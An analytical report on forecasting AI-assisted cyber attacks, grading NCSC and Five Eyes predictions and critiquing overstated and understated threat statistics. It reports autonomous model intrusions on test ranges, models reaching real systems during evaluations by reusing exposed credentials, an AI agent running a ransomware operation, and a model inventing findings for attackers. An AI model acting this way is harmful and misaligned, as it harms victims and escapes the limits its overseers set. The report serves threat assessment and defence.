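In July, AISI left open whether open-weight models could repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring. Kimi's results suggest that they can. But neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could solve Zero Energy, so the Astra models were still ahead of both.

Other estimates vary with what they measure:

- For cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. GLM-5.3 had 160 points in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests, and Kimi's weights weren't yet public.
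- For general ability, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also measured general ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

A security team that borrowed the 64-day figure would expect new hacking abilities to spread much sooner than the cyber tests suggest. The delay also depends on the date it is measured. By 3 December, Kimi's delay had grown from 64 days to 93 because no better open-weight model had come out in the past month. The delay keeps growing until the next strong release and then suddenly shrinks, so an average can be misleading on any particular day.

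An analyst can use these estimates to make a forecast that others can check. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, was available to testers by 23 October 2026. If the delay remains four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between about late February and late May 2027. The NCSC gives a less specific forecast, quoted by Martin, that today's closed frontier is "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027", which would mean a 55% to 75% chance on the yardstick. An open-weight model that solved Zero Energy would be strong confirmation. If none had done so by the end of 2027, the delay would probably have grown.

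Attackers may not follow that timetable. Some will gain access earlier, as GTG-1002 did by using Claude. Others will be slower to use the best model they can download, like the attacker in the South Korean bank cases, who relied mainly on one of DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models.

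## How have earlier forecasts held up?

The NCSC has published dated judgements about AI and cyber attacks since January 2024, and enough time has passed to compare many of them with what happened.

### The January 2024 assessment

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyber attacks and heighten their impact over the two years to about January 2026. The obvious place to look for an increase is the NCSC's own count of British incidents, which it publishes for years ending in August.

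| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents that needed the agency's support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The 2024 figures come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, which reports 371 supported incidents for the previous year. The later figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* and from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

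Supported incidents rose by 16% in the first year and then levelled off, while reports fell. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2025. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, these are incidents in the top three categories of the agency's severity scale, so they measure impact better than volume.

The 61% fall in 2026 is poor evidence that attacks became less serious until someone explains why it conflicts with the agency's weekly average. In April the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (Daily Maverick, 2026). The rate had held fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that pace the agency would have reached 80 incidents in January, yet 80 was the total for the whole year.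 The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, or Horne's average may have covered an earlier period.

Even a consistent count of attacks wouldn't show whether the forecast was right, because the forecast was about AI's contribution. The total could have fallen even if the NCSC was right, because arrests and better defences could have prevented more attacks than AI added. The agency wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of operations would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. By that test, British figures suggest that attackers succeeded in 2025 and failed in 2026, even though GTG-1002's use of Claude and the AI-assisted break-ins at more than 600 firewalls both happened in the 2026 reporting year.

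The NCSC also thought AI would likely contribute to the global ransomware threat, mainly by helping criminals get into networks. In the NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, the National Crime Agency considered it unlikely that another kind of cyber crime would replace ransomware in 2024. A year later, the NCSC still regarded ransomware as the most pressing cyber threat to the UK, according to Alston Privacy. How much AI contributed is unclear. The NCSC (2024) stated in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but this is weak confirmation because the statement is general and comes from the agency that made the forecast.

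### Who would benefit, and at which stage

The most detailed part of the 2024 assessment was a table of how much AI would help different attackers. The scale ran from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

| Stage or activity | Most capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Less skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
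| Deception, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The agency's ratings for lateral movement now look too low. GTG-1002 used Claude across the stages of its intrusions in September 2025, four months before the forecast period ended. The firewall attacker, whom Amazon judged to have limited skill, copied account databases from inside some victims' networks in early 2026. The agency also expected less skilled attackers to gain most from AI in deception, but most of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude to develop tools. Those accounts are an imperfect test of that forecast because they belonged to attackers of every skill level.

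The NCSC was right that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, but its explanation has held up less well. It thought attackers would need high-quality data to train AI for sophisticated operations, and that few groups besides the most capable states had enough. GTG-1002 instead used a commercial model that Anthropic had already trained. A shortage of training data might have kept most criminals out for years, but they can use models that others have trained, through a subscription, a stolen account or open weights. The agency did see a realistic possibility, a little under 50%, that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

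### The May 2025 assessment

In its next assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC was almost certain that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities and would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. There is good evidence for the first prediction, such as the working Firefox exploits that an open-weight model produced.

Evidence of more attacks took longer to appear. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September. Anyone grading the forecast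 in early November would probably have marked it too low.

The NCSC also expected attackers to exploit flaws even sooner after disclosure, but it gave no exact starting figure to compare with later measurements.

The forecast of wider access has held up well. The agency thought it highly likely that AI tools would spread to more states, criminals and other groups, and thousands of ARTEX consoles appeared online the following year. The agency was also almost certain that most groups would use or adapt existing models, as the attacker in the South Korean bank cases did with DeepSeek. It expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on commercial penetration-testing tools and sell the results as a service. With ARTEX, attackers could instead download a free tool. In November 2026, Flashpoint was still watching for paid services that run such frameworks.

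The third judgement was that AI was highly likely to increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. Martin quotes the NCSC as saying in November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

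This evidence supports the forecast fairly strongly, although the NCSC both made the forecast and is one of the main sources of evidence for it. CISA's agreement helps, but both agencies may miss unfamiliar techniques because investigators recognise known ones more easily.

The zero-day that hackers reportedly found with Cairn doesn't necessarily count against the judgement, because using a new flaw to break into a public-facing application is an established technique. The NCSC had separately judged that AI would highly likely make skilled attackers better at finding zero-days if they could adapt models or build their own. If investigators confirm the case, the surprise will be that the hackers used a public framework.

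### Were fully automated attacks "unlikely"?

The hardest judgement to grade is the NCSC's view that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely "to 2027". It said skilled people would need to stay involved, but expected them to keep automating parts of their attacks.

AISI's test results are the main reason to think the agency was wrong. In April 2026, less than a year after the assessment, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network without help. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had done the same to a hardened network, doing original security research in the process. If those runs count as fully automated, advanced attacks, the development the agency called unlikely has already happened.

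A defender of the forecast could reply that no security team was watching those networks and that the models began with some internal access. People have also still directed the work in reported attacks by criminals and states. GTG-1002's operators made the important decisions and had to check Claude's claims, some of which were false. ARTEX's users set its objectives, and even in its December warning, the FBI called the attacks only "largely" automated.

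In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to Martin. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents are better evidence of automation than a range test is, because the systems were real, but they are weaker evidence of advanced attacks, at least where the method was basic.

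The verdict therefore depends on what "fully automated" and "advanced" mean:

| Possible meaning of the forecast event | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model completes a sophisticated attack on a test network without help | It has happened on AISI's ranges |
| An attacker names a real target, and an agent completes a simple intrusion alone | It is plausible, but the agencies haven't published a full record of such a case |
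| An attacker names a well-defended target, and an agent completes a sophisticated intrusion alone | The reported criminal and state campaigns contain no confirmed example |
| An agent chooses the target as well as completing the intrusion | The criminal and state campaigns contain no confirmed example, although the evaluation incidents raise the possibility |

The word "development" suggests that the agency meant the ability to carry out such attacks, whether or not criminals were using it. If so, the range results are strong evidence that what the agency considered unlikely has happened, although nobody was defending the networks. If the forecast was about successful attacks on well-defended organisations, it has held so far. The second reading may matter more to a company deciding how to staff its security team, but the first is closer to what the agency wrote.

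The claim that skilled people would *need* to stay involved is weaker than the record of attacks suggests, because people may take part in an attack without being necessary to its technical work. A criminal may want to choose the victim and negotiate the ransom even if an agent could do everything in between, and neither job requires knowing how to break into a network. A knowledgeable operator was useful in 2025 because Claude invented findings, but the Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy without one.

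Even the deadline is ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean until the year begins, which leaves less than a month, or until it ends.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" and that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence.

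The statement gives no probability or final date, and it doesn't say what would count as a fundamental transformation. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to predict that the public would have wide access to advanced hacking models within the year. The article also notes that the agencies cited no classified evidence and that their reasoning resembled what outside experts had been publishing for months.

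The warning has held up well as CyberScoop interpreted it. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable at hacking to Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5. The agencies' statement didn't specifically mention public access, though, so some of the credit goes to CyberScoop's more precise version.

If the agencies meant a change in actual attacks, whether their forecast had come true depended on when it was checked. In September, three months after the warning, Martin reported no rise in attacks to match the extra software fixes, but the NCSC later said that a marked rise had begun that month. The forecast's timing was good, but the word "fundamentally" is harder to defend because the attacks still used familiar weaknesses.

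The Five Eyes cyber security agencies were trying to persuade executives to act, and "months" is probably more persuasive than a range of probabilities. A warning can also look wrong because executives acted on it. If they install fixes sooner, some of the attacks won't happen, and nobody can count those.

### What makes a forecast checkable

The NCSC's latest annual review contains a forecast that is easier to test because it specifies an event, a type of target, a date and a probability. According to Constantin, the agency considers it highly likely (80% to 90%) that by 2028 at least one ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware.

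The forecast still leaves open whether "AI-powered malware" means malware that an AI wrote or malware that queries a model while it runs. Under the first meaning, the forecast could come true without anyone knowing, because investigators can't always tell whether a criminal had AI's help writing code.

The forecast's criteria may also be easier to meet than they sound. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If states were behind about three-quarters of them, roughly 50 were not state-backed. The forecast would come true if just one of those was a qualifying ransomware attack, so its success would be little evidence of how common such attacks had become.

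People also tend to drop the probabilities when they repeat a forecast. ABC News reported the review's "highly likely" as "likely", and the NCSC wrote in its own headline that the UK was "facing" the attacks within two years. Readers who remember only the headline will call the agency wrong if no attack occurs, even though it allowed a 10% to 20% chance of that.

Forecasters can prevent most of these arguments by agreeing in advance who will decide the outcome and on what evidence. They can also forecast what AI can do separately from what attackers do with it. Instead of its 2025 judgement about automation, the NCSC could have written one forecast about a model completing an attack on a specified cyber range and another about real attacks. The second might give a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2027, a national cyber agency will document an agent stealing data from an organisation with an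 active security team after a person supplied only the target's name.

Any counts need the same definitions before and after the forecast, and its assumptions need clear definitions too. The NCSC assumed in 2024 that there would be no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the forecast period. Without a test for what counts as a breakthrough, forecasters could use that assumption to excuse almost any missed prediction about AI.

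A single event rarely refutes a stated probability. If the range results did fulfil the forecast about automation, then an event happened that the NCSC had given a 25% to 35% chance. Of ten independent events with a 30% chance each, about three should happen, and the chance that none will is only 3% (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). If a forecaster's "unlikely" events never happen, their real chances are probably lower than the word implies.

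One event can still help compare two forecasters. If a rival had given full automation a 5% chance, the event would favour the agency's 30% forecast by six to one. To grade a longer record, analysts often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

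Judgements that an agency calls almost certain should be wrong no more than about one time in twenty, so a single failure counts most against them. Five of the six key judgements in the NCSC's 2025 assessment include that term. Most are too broad to fail clearly, such as the judgement that AI would continue to make "elements of cyber intrusion operations" more effective. The forecast about full automation was much easier to contradict, but the agency put it in the body of the assessment rather than in the key judgements.

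## How do threat claims come to overstate what AI can do?

A forecaster who starts from an exaggerated account of current attacks will probably misjudge future ones, even if the forecast has a clear deadline and a sensible probability. Several of the best-known claims about AI and cyber crime overstated their evidence, as anyone who read the original documents could have seen.

### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and named the program PromptLock. The program contained written instructions for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which produced new code each time it ran, whereas most ransomware contains finished code.

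ESET hadn't seen the ransomware PromptLock used in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or a work in progress. The headline of TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* left this out and included the words "why we should all be worried", although the article did call PromptLock a proof of concept.

Within days, researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering identified the program as theirs. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ESET added this to its announcement on 3 September but still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description is defensible if "ransomware" means any software that can lock files for ransom, but many readers would take it to mean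 that criminals were using the software, and there was no sign of that.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the researchers automated only part of an attack. They had a model examine a computer, pick out sensitive files, attack them and write a ransom note tailored to the victim. But they assumed the attacker had already infected the computer, and they left out gaining administrator privileges, evading security software, spreading across a network and collecting the ransom. A criminal whose ransomware can't spread beyond the first machine may lock one employee's laptop, but is unlikely to shut down a factory.

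The university's publicity was worded less carefully than the paper. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* describes the work as showing that models could carry out "complete cyberattacks". A price of about $0.70 per complete attack also circulated, including in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. That sum covers the model's work on an infected machine, but not breaking in or collecting the ransom.

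### Where the 80% came from

ESET described PromptLock roughly correctly but was wrong about who had written it. A working paper from MIT's business school, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), had much more serious problems. It reported that groups using AI were behind 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents, or 80.83%.

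The 2,272 incidents are all the recorded attacks by eight gangs that the researchers labelled "AI-enabled", whether or not a particular attack involved AI. The evidence for the labels was also thin. For Akira, the gang behind 314 of the attacks, they cited a web page whose title described it as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but those attacks took place in 2024. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that the CISA advisories they cited for several other gangs don't mention AI. The researchers also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

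The total of 2,811 is just as doubtful. Another table in the paper lists ten gangs whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The 80.83% therefore appears to be eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten, not of all ransomware attacks worldwide. The other two gangs, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. The table's title describes all ten gangs as "AI associated", so by the paper's own labels the figure would be 100%.

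The wording also became stronger with repetition. The body of the paper describes the attacks as "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", while the executive summary states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) stated that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

In October Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took it down at the end of the month and promised an update. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. These points are reasonable, but none depends on the 80% in the title. MIT Sloan also removed references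 to the paper from an article on its own site, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. The article still recommends the same three kinds of defence as the paper, so the statistic can't have been essential to the advice.

### An 89% increase

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) contains a more careful statistic that was also overstated when repeated. The company found 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. "AI-enabled" describes the groups here, but CrowdStrike's press release (2026) applied it to the attacks, with the 89% figure shortened to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* also reports in its first sentence that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled.

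Other figures in the report suggest that CrowdStrike counted everything these groups did. Its chart of AI threats includes a 134% increase in incidents, and elsewhere the report gives the same increase for all 198 intrusions by Punk Spider, the gang behind Akira. If CrowdStrike used the same method throughout, an intrusion by Punk Spider counted towards the 89% even if the gang didn't use AI in it.

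Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies one year and 189 the next, and uses AI in ten of the second year's attacks. Someone could accurately report that attacks by an AI-enabled group rose 89%, even though the group used AI in only about 5% of that year's attacks.

The increase also has no established cause. A gang may grow because it recruits more people or buys more stolen passwords. A busier gang gives investigators more chances to catch it using AI, so the gangs identified as AI users may be the ones that were growing anyway. An analyst would need to compare them with similar gangs that didn't use AI to isolate its effect. CrowdStrike also recorded a 38% increase in China-linked activity, so 2025 may have been a busy year for attackers in general.

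In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a reply from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jiwon Lim wrote that the 89% "needs context" because most of the attacks relied on existing techniques. This corrects the headline more than the report, where CrowdStrike had already said that AI mainly enhanced established methods. Lim's main point is that AI makes old methods faster and cheaper, so the reply doesn't imply that AI made little difference.

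The press release also goes beyond the report by linking AI to a fall in average breakout time, which is how long a criminal intruder takes to move from the first machine to another.

| Year | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

The time was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The 40% drop in 2025 was the largest, so AI may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from the averages. The same paragraph of the press release mentions an intruder who began taking data within four minutes. According to the report, that intruder talked a law firm employee into granting remote access and then used ordinary file-transfer software. The report's account doesn't mention AI.

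The press release also contains a plain mistake. The report describes a 42% increase in the number of flaws that attackers exploited before public disclosure. The press release gives this as "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure", which is a different and much more frightening claim.

### Did the attack need AI?

"AI ransomware" can mean very different things. Imagine a gang that carries out 100 attacks in a year. It uses a chatbot in 40 of them, mostly to polish ransom notes. In five of those 40, the chatbot writes a program that nobody in the gang could have written, and the attack would have failed without it.

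| Claim | Attacks that fit | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A group that uses AI carried out the attack | 100 | One confirmed use of AI by the group |
| The group used AI in the attack | 40 | Traces from each attack |
| The attack would have failed without AI | 5 | A comparison with similar attacks made without AI |

All three counts are accurate, but the last is closest to what analysts mean by uplift. The first is by far the easiest to produce, because a single chat log or AI-written script is enough to label a whole group.

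The second and third claims can differ widely. In 2025, the Russian group Fancy Bear used malware called LAMEHUG against Ukrainian government bodies. The malware queried a language model during the attack to help collect information, but CrowdStrike found that it was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware.

The breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence that AI can make a difference in an attack. According to CSIS, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to study hundreds of servers and achieved far more than would have been possible without them, though the operator still directed every stage.

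Experiments can sometimes measure directly how much AI helps attackers. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-written phishing emails than on traditional ones. The finding covers clicks rather than break-ins, but a comparison like this is better evidence of AI's contribution than a count of attacks by groups that use AI.

CSIS probably overstates the proceeds of one AI-assisted scheme. It credits a North Korean operation, in which operatives use AI to get remote jobs under false identities, with about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That total probably includes a $1.46 billion theft that CrowdStrike attributes to a different North Korean group, which tampered with a supplier's software.

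### From a test machine to a company

The NYU prototype started on a computer that was already infected. To estimate the danger to a company, an analyst has to multiply the probabilities of all the necessary steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded.

Suppose a model can find and lock the important files on an infected machine 90% of the time. An attacker has a 5% chance of getting into a particular company and, once inside, a 30% chance of reaching those files before the defenders respond. The chance of a successful attack is then 1.35% (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.90). Quoting the laboratory's 90% as the risk to the company would overstate that risk 67-fold. Even a model that locked the files every time would raise the overall chance only to 1.5%, because most attempts would still fail before the attacker reached the files.

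Raz and colleagues expect ransomware whose code changes on every run to make traditional defences ineffective. Their threat model excludes techniques for evading security software, so the prototype wasn't built to test this prediction. The prediction is plausible for products that recognise known code. Other products look for suspicious behaviour, and ransomware has to open and alter many files however its code is written. Raz and colleagues themselves published the prototype's behavioural traces to help defenders build better tools.

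AISI disclosed that nobody was defending its ranges. The overstatement comes when somebody repeats the success rate without that condition.

### Who gains from an alarming claim?

CrowdStrike sells software and services for detecting intruders. The foreword to its report moves from the speed of AI-assisted attackers to the need for "a single platform", which CrowdStrike sells. Safe Security, which employed two of the MIT paper's four authors, sells a product that uses AI to estimate a company's cyber risk. The paper recommended AI-driven risk estimates and cited a Safe Security blog post in support. Gooding adds that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published the paper, so MIT's name may have led readers to think the paper was more independent than it was.

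Reporting on fears of AI attacks can also increase those fears. Gooding describes a CrowdStrike-sponsored survey of 1,100 security leaders, in which 38% of chief information security officers ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey measured what they feared, which presumably depended partly on what they had read. A news site then reported the result under a headline that called the concern justified, which other security officers could read before the next survey.

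A company that reports criminal misuse of its model advertises the model's power, as critics of Anthropic's GTG-1002 report noted, but it also risks lawsuits and regulation. Universities benefit from attention too, and claiming a "first" attracts more of it than carefully describing a prototype's limits. Sceptics also have interests, as with Gooding's article, which appeared on the blog of Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious software packages.

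A security company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but doesn't refute it. These companies see more attacks than almost anyone else, and forecasters who ignored them would have very little evidence. CrowdStrike's report also contains most of the material needed to correct its press release. When a company's headline conflicts with its technical pages, the technical pages are usually more reliable.

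### What overstatement costs

The most immediate cost of overstated claims is money spent on the wrong defenses. CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders often signed in with real accounts and used legitimate tools. A company that read about PromptLock and bought a product to catch AI-written malware might have gained more by requiring multi-factor authentication at every sign-in. Beaumont said in October 2025 that real ransomware cases mostly began with stolen passwords and a lack of multi-factor authentication. Lim warns that defenders who fixate on exotic attacks risk "preparing for the wrong fight". Neither estimates how much money companies have diverted, so the amount is unknown.

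False alarms also make true warnings less informative. Suppose that 20 of every 200 rumoured threats are real. A careful security company warns about 16 of the real threats and nine of the others, so 64% of its warnings are right. A careless rival warns about the same 16 real threats and 90 of the others, so only 15% of its warnings are right. Both companies detect the same real threats, but a customer could sensibly ignore most of the careless company's warnings and would then miss real threats it had correctly identified.

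Bad figures can also mislead governments. A minister who believed that AI drove 80% of ransomware might expect controls on AI models to prevent most of it. If the gangs mainly used AI for small conveniences, the controls would barely hinder them. CSIS therefore advises policymakers to strengthen ordinary protections and the ability to detect and respond to attacks, rather than design policy around speculative worst cases.

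An exaggerated estimate can also make forecasters complacent about later growth. A share can't exceed 100%, so an analyst who accepted the 80% figure for 2024 would have expected AI's role in ransomware to grow only a little more. If AI's real share was 5% and it later rose to 30%, that analyst might mistake a sixfold increase for a decline.

### When is a false alarm worth it?

NYU defended its prototype as an early warning that would let defenders prepare before criminals adopted the technique. SecurityWeek made a similar argument in September 2025, reporting that AI-powered ransomware had arrived even though PromptLock wasn't an example of it.

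Later events support the warning. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, which it considers the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. After its initial deployment, the agent carried out the intrusion by itself, according to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026). In October 2025 Beaumont had said that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident. His statement was useful evidence about 2025, but as a forecast it would have been wrong within nine months.

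A company should act on a warning if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *L* is the loss that the response would then prevent, and *C* is the cost of the response. Suppose the loss is €500,000. Rehearsing recovery from backups for €5,000 is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%, but a specialised product that costs €200,000 and prevents the same loss is worthwhile only above 40%. The rehearsal would also help against ordinary ransomware, so it might be worth doing even if the AI threat isn't real.

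JADEPUFFER shows how useful simple defenses can be. The agent got in through a known vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. CrowdStrike reports that attackers had been exploiting the same flaw since April 2025, four months before PromptLock became public. Installing the fix would have kept both the agent and the earlier human attackers from getting in this way.

Early warning is therefore easiest to justify when the recommended response is cheap and useful anyway, and when the people issuing the warning say plainly what they have and haven't seen. ESET did reasonably well at disclosing what it knew, since it said that it had found no attacks and published the program's true origin within about a week. Siegel's defence of the MIT paper is weaker. The 80% figure was about attacks that had already happened, so it gave companies no extra time to prepare, and a warning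 about the future would have been just as useful without it.

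## How do threat claims come to understate it?

An analyst who once believed a figure like MIT's 80% may react by waiting for firm proof of every claim, which usually arrives late for AI-assisted attacks. Low estimates can be as wrong as high ones, and their errors are often harder to spot because many begin with an accurate test result or remark that nobody has seen a certain kind of attack.

### Results that go out of date

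Irregular gave the same hacking challenges to GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

| Irregular's test | Success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges on real systems | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Whole attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

If a researcher had studied an attack framework with Sol over the summer and published the results in November, the paper would probably have described a much weaker system than the same framework running on Astra. Readers couldn't have corrected for this by scaling up the old figures, because the success rate more than quadrupled on the easy challenges but only doubled on the medium ones. The zeros in the elite category may also hide some progress, since a model that almost finishes a challenge can score the same as one that fails at once.

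A threat claim can name the right model but cite an outdated result. According to the figures in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a claim made in June using Claude Mythos Preview's April score on The Last Ones would have given half the success rate of a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

Some tests stop being useful because models get everything right. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Even a much stronger model couldn't score higher than Astra on the old version. However, someone who took the 100% as Astra's success rate on new flaws would have greatly overstated that rate.

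AISI needed five months to build the Zero Energy range. If much stronger models keep arriving every three or four months, testers who need that long to build a replacement will sometimes have no test hard enough for the newest models.

Companies' own risk assessments go out of date too. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now thinks that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably obsolete. That would include the NCSC's own 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely. The agency's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028.

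### Tests that measure too little

An agent can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its hacking ability. A tool may crash, the model may run out of tokens, or the tester may end the run too soon. GPT-6 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester who ended every run after a day would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures. A genuine success has fewer possible explanations, so analysts need to examine failures more closely.

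Testing a model without a framework can also produce a low result. Booz Allen left frameworks out of its own ranking and warns that doing so "materially understates the risk".

Refusals can distort a result even more. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that Sol could complete 40% of the tasks in another test and Astra 80%, and that both refused tasks at these rates regardless of difficulty. Sol would complete about 16% of the tasks (0.40 × 0.41) and Astra about 7% (0.80 × 0.085), even though Astra was capable of completing twice as many.

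The 7% would be a fair estimate of what Astra gives a user who accepts its refusals, so it might suit an analyst studying casual misuse. But a determined user may get more, and the score doesn't measure what an equally capable model would provide if it didn't refuse. AISI avoided this problem on Zero Energy by switching the safeguards off.

AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which leaves open how much more the models can do. An analyst who assumes more ability than the tests showed needs a reason for each increase, because otherwise the weakness of a test could be used to justify any estimate. The NCSC went a little further than the findings. In a passage that KBY Technologies quotes, it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of two official security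 standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. It also said that the results didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### When a 5% success rate isn't low

A reader who learns that an agent fails 95% of the time may conclude that it is harmless. The conclusion would be reasonable if attackers had only one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

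1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Zhuo and colleagues build their threat model around this kind of persistence. Their attacker wants to maximize total profit across many different victims and doesn't care which ones pay, so failed attempts matter little if each is cheap.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and you can't tell from an average success rate whether they are. For example, two agents could both succeed 5% of the time. Agent A has a 5% chance on every attempt against every company. Agent B knows a single trick that always works against one company in twenty and never works against the others.

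| Chance of at least one success | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts against one randomly chosen company | 92% | 5% |
| One attempt against each of 50 randomly chosen companies | 92% | 92% |

Trying again doesn't help Agent B against a company where its trick fails. But the two agents are equally useful to a criminal who will take any victim. So the formula is more reliable for an attack on many separate targets than for repeated attacks on the same one, unless the targets all share a defence that stops the agent.

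Real agents fall between A and B, and they can also improve from one attempt to the next. According to Martin, the NCSC says the frameworks search exhaustively and learn instantly from their failures. If the tenth attempt uses what the first nine revealed, its chance of success may be well above 5%, in which case the formula will give too low an answer.

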